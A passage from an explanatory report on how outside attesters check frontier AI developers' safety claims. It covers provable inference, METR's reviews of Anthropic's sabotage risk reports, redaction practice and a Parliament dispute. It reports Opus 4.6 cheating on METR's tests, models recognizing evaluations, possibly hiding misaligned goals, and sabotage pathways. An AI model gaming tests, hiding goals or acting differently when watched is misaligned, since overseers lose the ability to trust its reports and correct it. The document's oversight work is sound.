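
*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that the research group FAR.AI organized with the Center for AI Safety, adds that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a problem if the developer whose claims are being checked owns the building where the enclaves are housed. The account also says that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

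### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can provide similar evidence without a trusted chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype released in November 2026. The developer publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights, called a cryptographic commitment, and can then attach a proof to each reply that a model with those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

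Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that, without provable inference, an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. A developer could give the evaluator a cautious version and sell a less cautious one, or send the wrong file by mistake.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, so a 1,024-token request took a little over nine seconds. Checking each proof took about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

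Even so, a proof uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Developers are unlikely to produce a proof for every reply, but an attester needs far fewer proofs than that. One H100 could produce proofs for 10,000 test answers of about 1,000 tokens each in about 25 hours, and an ordinary computer could check them in about two days. The attester could also demand proofs for a random sample of replies to customers, chosen after the developer had sent them. If the developer had secretly used another model for 5% of replies, a sample of 100 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

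This plan assumes that an honest developer can always produce a proof, but Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that it can't always do so. AI models normally run on floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step. FlashProve proves the calculation for an integer version of the model, and the two versions can give different answers, especially in long texts or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. If Song is right, an attester could not treat every missing proof as a sign of cheating.

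Song's alternative checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation that the developer actually ran, and allows for rounding. Its guarantee is looser. With the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation in a given category and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would increase the resources needed for the proof to about 6.6 times the current level. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses sampling to avoid a full proof. *Sable* (2026) describes another full proof system, but it doesn't yet keep the weights secret, and its proofs are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's.

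Anthropic's researchers used machine-checked mathematics to prove the main security properties of the FlashProve protocol. They don't promise that the running code matches the protocol exactly, and Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". Anthropic is also a developer whose claims such a tool would help to check. It has published the code, so an attester can inspect the tool or write its own program to check the proofs.

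An attester could also rerun the model on a sample of recorded requests and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. This is simpler, but it requires access to the weights. The same model can also give slightly different answers to the same request because GPUs may add numbers in a different order.

### A valid proof of a poor test

Hardware and cryptography can establish which program ran, on which model, and what result it gave, but not whether the test measures safety. Schnabl and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, a summarizing task and a set of toxic conversations. A signed score on the multiple-choice questions would be very hard to fake, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether a model has hidden goals. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the enclave will still record the good behaviour accurately.

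A proof also can't correct bad data. Suppose a developer's monitoring system has logged 40 serious incidents, and the developer deletes 30 before giving the log to an enclave. The enclave will correctly count ten, and the chip will sign the result. To catch this, the attester needs to check how the log was made, for instance by causing a few incidents itself and seeing whether they appear.

Proving that something did not happen is harder still. A developer might prove that it trained one model as it said, while training another elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the higher levels to account for all of a company's computing power. If a company has 100,000 chips and its declared work accounts for only 90,000 of them, the auditor can ask what the other 10,000 were used for. The workshop's participants also discussed sensors that measure how much electricity the chips use. These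 sensors give only a rough picture of what a data centre is doing, but that makes them less likely to expose trade secrets, and they don't depend on the developer's records.

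## Wording the conclusion and disclosing what was redacted

An attester has to word its conclusion for readers who will never see the evidence it checked. Auditors take most of their wording from a standard, but AI attesters have no such standard, so METR devised its own wording for three reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and May 2026.

### Separate grades for reasoning, information and agreement

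In October 2025 METR graded 16 claims from Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, including the overall conclusion and a claim about each of the nine pathways. It considered up to three questions for each claim:

- Analytical rigor: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic realistic about how strong its evidence is?
- Adequacy of information: does Anthropic explain the evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up doubts by sharing more?
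- Agreement: does METR think that evidence from the report or from elsewhere strongly supports the claim?

METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and "mostly" agreed with the other two, but it gave lower grades for the information behind two of the claims it agreed with. Those claims were that sabotage of particular safety research and poisoning of future training data each added little risk. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of these kinds of sabotage, and METR thought current systems might conceivably manage them if the company took no precautions. Someone who read only whether METR agreed with each claim would think it had found little to criticize.

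Separate grades for the information and the reasoning also help the developer decide what to do. It can publish more if the information is inadequate, but it may need new experiments or a more modest claim if the reasoning is weak.

The names of the grades matter too. In October METR used "Sufficient", "Non-critical" and "Critical". "Non-critical" meant that METR had found at least one significant issue but did not believe it changed the key conclusion. Many readers would take "non-critical" to mean trivial. By March 2026 METR had given this grade a clearer name, "Significant issue(s)".

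### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic gave METR its report with and without the redactions, and asked for public comment on them. METR applied four tests:

- Scope: what did Anthropic remove, and how much? The redactions were relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the status of its internal research.
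- Justification: did METR accept the stated reasons? It agreed that everything Anthropic had removed was either open to misuse or commercially sensitive.
- Balance: did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? METR thought they did.
- Materiality: did any redaction bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

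The materiality test is too narrow as worded, because a redaction can also bear on a claim the attester agrees with. METR agreed, partly based on redacted information, that the low risk extended to Claude Opus 4.1. METR disclosed this to readers, although its own test didn't strictly require it to. An attester that adopts the test should ask whether a redaction affects any part of its conclusion.

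METR also attested that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred in the text. An attester can confirm this by comparing the redacted and unredacted versions. The draft Anthropic sent METR included replacement text as well as proposed cuts, so without this confirmation readers might suspect that the company had marked some cuts and concealed others with replacement text. METR's confirmation lets readers see which arguments have gaps and treat the rest of the text as complete.

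A developer can also tell readers what kind of evidence it has withheld. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic revised the public report to disclose that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers still didn't get the figures, but they knew what METR had relied on.

### An accepted conclusion with an uncertain key claim

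Anthropic's next sabotage risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed it twice, because Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the first review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version, and a second review with the same title covers the 3 March version.

Anthropic made five redactions and gave the reason for each in a footnote. It labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR would have changed the public safety label to mention operational security as well. That correction is useful because readers may accept "public safety" more readily than a company's wish to keep its own security arrangements private. METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought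 Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it marked "Uncertain" one of the four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment.

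Another of Anthropic's key claims was that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. METR agreed, which was easy to do because the claim only describes what the assessment found. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden such goals, and METR was unsure about that.

METR expected that models could recognize Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial and wanted to know how much this changed their behaviour. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. Its examples of clear misbehaviour included 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tests of how long a task the models could complete. METR found five such runs for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

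METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. Public use is better evidence about the model's abilities than about its goals, because a model that can hide its goals from testers might also hide them from customers. The claim METR marked "Uncertain" is therefore the best place to start looking for what could overturn its conclusion.

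Readers also need to know which version of Anthropic's report METR reviewed. Between its February and March reviews, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones in response to Anthropic's revisions. In February, METR only "mostly" agreed that models trained under Anthropic's current practices were relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. It objected that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, when such goals could also arise at other stages of training. In March, it agreed with the claim. Anthropic had improved its argument, but the model, Opus 4.6, had not changed. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the February review because it covers the report as METR first received it.

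### "Issue resolved by private correspondence"

METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. When an answer settled one of METR's doubts but did not appear in Anthropic's report, METR kept the issue in its review and labeled it "Issue resolved by private correspondence". Readers can see that METR had a doubt and dropped it, but not necessarily why.

For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR first objected that this was weak evidence without an analysis of the cause. Anthropic then told METR something about the cause, and METR dropped the objection. Readers still don't know what the cause was, so they can't judge whether METR was right to drop it.

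METR was able to disclose more about another doubt. It had wanted Anthropic to check whether the model wrote about its decisions to cheat on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic answered that the model generally did. METR reports this answer but does not say whether it saw the transcripts or took Anthropic's word for it.

The most informative entry concerns an issue that METR downgraded from significant to minor. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains a model, for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that a basic check by staff had found nothing more worrying in those than in the rest. From this entry, readers can see what was wrong, what Anthropic did about it and how much doubt remained.

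A developer's private answers can also raise doubts about its evidence. Anthropic told METR that there were problems with an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

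An attester that uses this label should state how serious the issue was originally, as METR usually did. It should also say whether the developer answered with data or only an explanation, and whether the attester checked the answer. Ideally, the developer would publish the answer. Anthropic did this for one issue by adding information to its March version, and METR then removed the issue.

The four redaction tests do not cover these private answers. METR judged the five passages that Anthropic had cut from its report, but said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the privately shared information. This limitation applied more widely in METR's May 2026 review of the automated research and development part of Anthropic's February report. That part had no marked redactions, but it relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and a staff survey that were not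 public. A report without redactions may still omit sensitive evidence, because a company can leave that evidence out from the start.

### Agreeing with a conclusion without accepting the argument

The May review also shows that an attester can agree with a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. METR agreed, based on outside evidence, that the risk from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

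Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. As METR pointed out, the responses to this question were therefore compatible with any chance from zero to 50%, a range far too wide to support a conclusion of "very low".

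METR also thought that ruling out full automation was not enough. If AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction, AI development could still speed up dramatically.

A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion about the risk without finding the developer's case sufficient to support it. A customer deciding whether to use Opus 4.6 may care mostly about the risk. A regulator deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next risk report should care more about the case, because the next model will not have had months of public use when Anthropic decides whether to release it.

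METR's grades do not clearly separate these two opinions. The table shows some of the grades, using the later version of the March and May reviews.

| Review | Claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| October 2025 | Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
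| March 2026 | Misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 create a very small but real risk of catastrophe | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| May 2026 | Being far from full automation is enough to call the risk low | Significant issue(s) | Not graded | Uncertain |

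The main conclusions in March and May have identical grades, although METR called the evidence "inadequate" only in May. The agreement grade takes account of evidence from any source. Outside evidence also affects the severity grade, which depends on whether an issue would change METR's conclusion. METR wrote that without such evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic had not then supplied enough. A fourth grade, for whether the developer's own evidence would be enough by itself, would have shown the difference between the two reviews.

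METR proposed correcting the miscounted survey response by saying that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one did not answer the question directly. METR had made the same mistake in its own March review, where it wrote that all five employees who first gave higher answers had later changed them. It learned of the missing answer only afterwards. An attester that repeats a developer's summary can repeat its errors, so it should ask for the individual answers.

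### How much of a review to publish

Developers sometimes publish less about a review than Anthropic and METR did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares four levels of disclosure. The paper is about whether a company follows its own safety framework, the policy it has adopted for keeping catastrophic risks acceptable. This is a narrower question than METR's, and it is separate from whether the policy is good enough.

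| What the company discloses | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Staff may be more open with the reviewers | Outsiders get no assurance |
| That a review took place, and perhaps the overall result | The company gains some credit at little risk to its secrets | Outsiders get minimal assurance, and the company has less reason to fix problems |
| A summary report | Outsiders get more assurance, and the company has more reason to fix problems | Readers may suspect that it leaves out bad findings |
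| A detailed report with planned follow-up, redacted where necessary | The company is more accountable, and others can learn from it | Readers may suspect the redactions, and the company may resist publishing bad results |

The company can also disclose different amounts to different people. In the most thorough approach that Homewood and colleagues suggest, the company publishes a summary and shares a fuller version privately with large customers, industry bodies and government. In a less ambitious approach, the public gets only the overall result. They suggest that the reviewer write the summary, to reduce bias.

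A summary can work well for a question of compliance. In one example, a company wants to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model, and the reviewer checks five measures, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case and whether it reviews possible threats every quarter. The reviewer could write, "The company had four of the five measures in place, and had not named the monitors." This short statement reveals no secrets and gives readers most of what they need.

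A claim that catastrophic risk is very low can't be reduced to five yes-or-no answers. METR's three reviews list its individual disagreements and the reasons for them, which is more detail than the public summary that Homewood and colleagues propose. Claims that depend on judgment need that detail. But many readers won't get through 20 pages, so the attester also needs a short statement that is accurate when read alone.

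### An illustrative statement with notes

The indented passages below are an example of such a statement. The company, model, attester and figures are all invented.

> Company A claims that Model M is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's safety research. We agree, based on the company's risk report, our own tests, and ten weeks of public use without a known serious incident. The evidence in the risk report is not enough by itself to establish the claim.

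The attester puts its opinion of the risk next to its opinion of the argument, so that a journalist or salesperson is less likely to quote one without the other. It also names the outside evidence, which lets readers judge how much weight to give ten weeks of public use.

> **Criteria** Company A defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 1 in 1,000 in the 12 months after release. It published this definition before running the tests we examined. We considered whether the claim meets this definition, but not whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable.

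Few developers have put numbers on such phrases. If Company A had given no figure, the attester should have said what it took "very unlikely" to mean. The last sentence keeps readers from mistaking agreement about the size of a risk for approval of the risk.

> This statement covers version 2.1 of Model M, as Company A used it on 30 April 2027, and the risk report dated 28 April. It lapses if the company trains the model further or gives it access to more internal systems.

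METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report show why the statement needs the date of the risk report as well as the model version.

> We had access to the model for six weeks and could read its reasoning. We could search the monitoring logs for March and April ourselves. We made 31 requests for other records. Company A met 27 in full and two in part. It refused to give us the training logs from before January or the notes of a meeting about the release date.

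Jurkovic and colleagues opened their October 2026 review with a short note on scope and access. This specimen also lists what the company refused to share, so readers can see that the missing training logs might matter a lot and the missing meeting notes might not.

> We asked Company A to confirm ten assumptions. We checked five against records and two in interviews, and accepted three on the company's word. Our conclusion depends on one of those three assumptions, that the company never penalized the model for the content of its reasoning.

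The ten assumptions work like METR's assurance checklist. The attester also names the unchecked answer that matters most, which readers could not identify from the totals.

> Company A settled two of our doubts in private. One was about a gap in the monitoring logs, which the company explained by a server failure that we confirmed. It settled the other with test results that we cannot describe. We did not repeat the tests. Without those results, we would have reported a significant issue with the company's reasoning.

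Even for the secret answer, readers learn what kind of evidence it was, that nobody repeated the tests, and how much the attester trusted the company, which METR's label often leaves unclear.

> Four of our five reviewers support this conclusion. The fifth thinks the evidence is too weak to say whether the risk is below 1 in 1,000, mainly because the model appeared to recognize 40% of our tests.

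Each of METR's three reviews gives only a collective view, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed. Disagreement matters most when the conclusion depends on judgment. A dissenter's reason would be more useful than a count such as four to one, because the reviewers worked together and their opinions aren't independent.

> Company A could remove non-public information from this statement but could not change or block our conclusions. It removed two passages from the full version, and we have marked where each occurred. One gives the computing power used in training and did not affect our conclusion. The other describes a weakness in the monitoring system. That weakness made us less confident, and readers who saw the passage would probably think the risk somewhat higher than our published reasons suggest.

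METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) said in one sentence that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. By November METR was also stating what rights the developer had. The specimen adds whether the redacted evidence made the conclusion more or less reassuring, because a reader can't infer this from knowing only that a redaction mattered. A developer may object that this reveals too much, so the attester should secure the right to disclose it before the work starts.

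> We would withdraw our agreement if training records showed that Company A had penalized the model's written reasoning, if the monitoring system missed more than 5% of planted sabotage attempts in a repeat test, or if anyone confirmed a case of deliberate sabotage by this model.

In October 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what would overturn its conclusion. The same advice applies to attesters. A journalist, a regulator or a later attester could look for each condition here, and the attester would struggle to explain it away if it came true.

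## A worked case: METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published two documents about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. One reviews Anthropic's claims on the subject in its August risk report, so it is an attestation in the strict sense. The other is an investigation, in which METR gathered evidence inside the company and made its own estimate. Both drew on the same period of access, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from either.

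The question matters because a company whose AI helps build the next AI may move faster than outsiders can assess the risks. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. The version in force since July 2026 has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, it is plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

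### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's access ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, most of which METR used to analyse the data.

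*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented. METR could not have answered the question with ten days' access to a finished model, which is what it had for its other evaluations that autumn, because a model's replies don't show how quickly the company built it.

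Even a simple record can be valuable, such as the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which Brinsa singles out. Outsiders normally date progress by public releases, but a company's researchers may use a model for months before the company releases it, if it ever does. With the internal dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

The access also had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that it gave METR more than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't offered the chance, so it depended on Anthropic for their benchmark scores. Rerunning a few of the benchmarks would have been an easy way to check some of the most important numbers in the analysis.

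### About twice as fast

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. The estimate doesn't cover tasks such as deciding which research question is worth a year's work. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team accepted "about twice", but according to Brinsa they were not unanimous.

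The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers the possible error in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the way the index is built. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so a rise from 140 to 150 represents the same progress as a rise from 150 to 160 only if the index correctly reflects how much harder the later tasks are. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. Anyone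 who quotes a single range for the benchmark result should probably quote this wider one.

METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers and got a much lower figure, 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

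The starting period also matters. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. The unreleased models are evidence against this, because their scores made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz says that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in a system card. The speed-up is therefore still substantial without the unreleased scores, though that estimate also relies on Anthropic's figures.

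Press reports dropped much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, presented 1.3 to 3 as the factor by which progress might accelerate further, while other accounts give it as METR's range for the current rate. An attester can reduce such mistakes by putting the range and the restriction in the same sentence as the headline number.

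### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this judgment substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out one other explanation, that Anthropic had simply increased its training compute faster than before. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

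Anthropic's employees disagreed. Brinsa recounts that one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

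The 80% figure also means that a company could be progressing twice as fast as before although AI has not doubled its speed. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be progressing at a rate of 1.2 without AI's contribution. AI therefore makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times with METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall rate, and about 2.1 times with a rate of 3.

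Outsiders can at least test whether METR's numbers are consistent with each other. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, did this with a simple model in which progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and only methods improve faster, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She settled on a range of two to three times.

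Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two contribute equally and computing power follows its earlier trend, labour has to grow by a factor equal to the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raised her estimate to about ten.

This is close to the 12 that employees reported, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But she says her estimate is very uncertain, and a few different assumptions could change it a lot. The match shows that a doubling is compatible with what employees say about their work, but it can't show that AI caused 80% of the doubling.

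### What Anthropic removed

The published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Faisal, that evidence included indicators of algorithmic progress, detailed analyses of what might hold development back, and projections of future models' performance. Anthropic received the complete report on 22 October, two weeks before METR published the redacted version.

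Redactions removed most of the visible support for two of METR's conclusions. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are redacted. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. A shortage of chips for experiments would be one example. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. That omission is serious for anyone trying to forecast the next year, because a doubling that soon levels off is much less dangerous than one that leads to another.

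METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Readers can therefore see where a conclusion relies on hidden evidence, but they can't tell how strong that evidence is.

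In October 2025, METR said it accepted Anthropic's reasons for redacting and thought the balance was reasonable, which were two of the four tests it applied then. In its 2026 assessment, it quoted Anthropic's reason but, according to Brinsa, did not endorse it. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on X. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. McCandlish argued that they protected commercial secrets and kept rivals from learning how to speed up their own research. This argument has some merit. A rival could use even an analysis of bottlenecks to decide where to spend its money, and if the speed of AI development is a danger, helping rivals keep pace would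 increase it. But Anthropic also gains commercially from the secrecy, and it alone decided what to remove.

### What a reader can check

The table separates what outsiders can check from what they have to accept from METR or Anthropic.

| Finding | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | Scores of released models, and how much METR's estimate changes under other assumptions | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, which METR did not try for itself |
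| Overall improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast | Whether the benchmark results are compatible with this | METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic redacted |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Rough outside estimates of Anthropic's computing power | Internal data that METR examined |
| AI caused about 80% of the speed-up | Whether the figure is plausible under simple models such as Cotra's | METR's judgment, including the reasons that Anthropic redacted |
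| Nothing clearly stands in the way of further acceleration | Whether progress does accelerate over the next year or two | METR's analysis of bottlenecks |
| Anthropic's private August estimate was close to two | The wording of the public version | METR's account of the private version, which Anthropic had a chance to redact |

Some of this will become easier to check when Anthropic releases a model that METR counted as internal, because other people can then run the benchmarks and compare the scores. But Anthropic may never release some models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions one, Model 2, that Anthropic disclosed in August and has no plans to release.

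Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. It has seen all the evidence, so its agreement makes a gross error by METR less likely, but that agreement isn't an independent check. Readers also can't assume the company was reluctant to agree, because rapid progress may attract investors even though it worries regulators, and Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in the month the report appeared. The evaluators' own expectations are more reassuring. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they don't seem to have gone in looking for one.

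### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, two days after METR's access began. The report covered the period to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems. Anthropic also publicly acknowledged that research had sped up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

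According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Anthropic could have written the same public sentence if its estimate had been 1.2. This matters more because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling of progress as a threshold, so many readers would have taken the sentence to mean that the company was safely below it.

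METR corrected that impression in its companion review. It agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had shared the private one, along with extensive other data. The comparison was probably the most useful thing METR's access gave the public. Readers don't need expertise in AI research to understand that a company publicly said a threshold had not yet been crossed while privately thinking it might have been, and METR could explain the difference without publishing any secrets about how Anthropic trains its models.

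METR's estimate for October does not by itself prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was slow for part of that period, the recent rate could be twice METR's baseline and still less than twice the policy's. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

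In a filing at the beginning of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. The amendment came less than three months after the public version of the risk report, and readers still can't tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from reinterpreting old evidence.

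### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November the British MP Liam Byrne wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland. Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, which had opened an AI inquiry in September and had questioned senior staff from Anthropic and three other developers. Faisal reports that Byrne asked for either the unredacted report or the missing material in some other form, and for an explanation of each redaction. The deadline was 4 December.

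White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline and refused to provide either the report or the omitted information. The letter repeats McCandlish's argument about rivals and commercial secrets. White also made an unusually direct concession: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

White gave one reason for all the redactions, so the committee got little of the explanation it had asked for. Anthropic was more specific in its earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gave a reason in a footnote for each of five redactions. A similar list of reasons for METR's assessment would have let the committee ask why a particular piece of evidence was sensitive, and whether it would still be sensitive in a year.

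Byrne replied the same day and narrowed the request to a confidential copy of the unredacted report by 11 December. Byrne (2026) accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a parliamentary committee. Byrne adds that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces a concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

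Byrne seems right on the narrow point. White's reason is that rivals could learn from the material, and a committee of MPs is not a rival. Financial auditing depends on the same distinction, since inspectors can see an auditor's working papers but investors never do. Anthropic had also shown the evidence to one outside body, METR, so the company can't hold that no outsider should ever see it.

Anthropic could reasonably worry that the report would leak or that the committee would publish it. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published many of them. Anthropic might therefore want the members to read the report on its premises without taking copies. The members would probably need a technical adviser, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

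The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed a more forceful method, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, supports the proposal. A subpoena would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill, although the company could contest it in court.

No reply to Byrne's second letter was public by 5 December. If Anthropic does share the report in confidence, the committee, much like METR, will be able to tell the public whether the evidence is convincing but not show them the evidence.

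## Public statements by government bodies about confidential evidence

Britain and the United States each have a government body whose technical staff test AI models, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither is a regulator, and neither can approve a model or block its release.

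### What the two institutes publish

AISI publishes its methods, some of its software, and short accounts of its tests on named models. In spring 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

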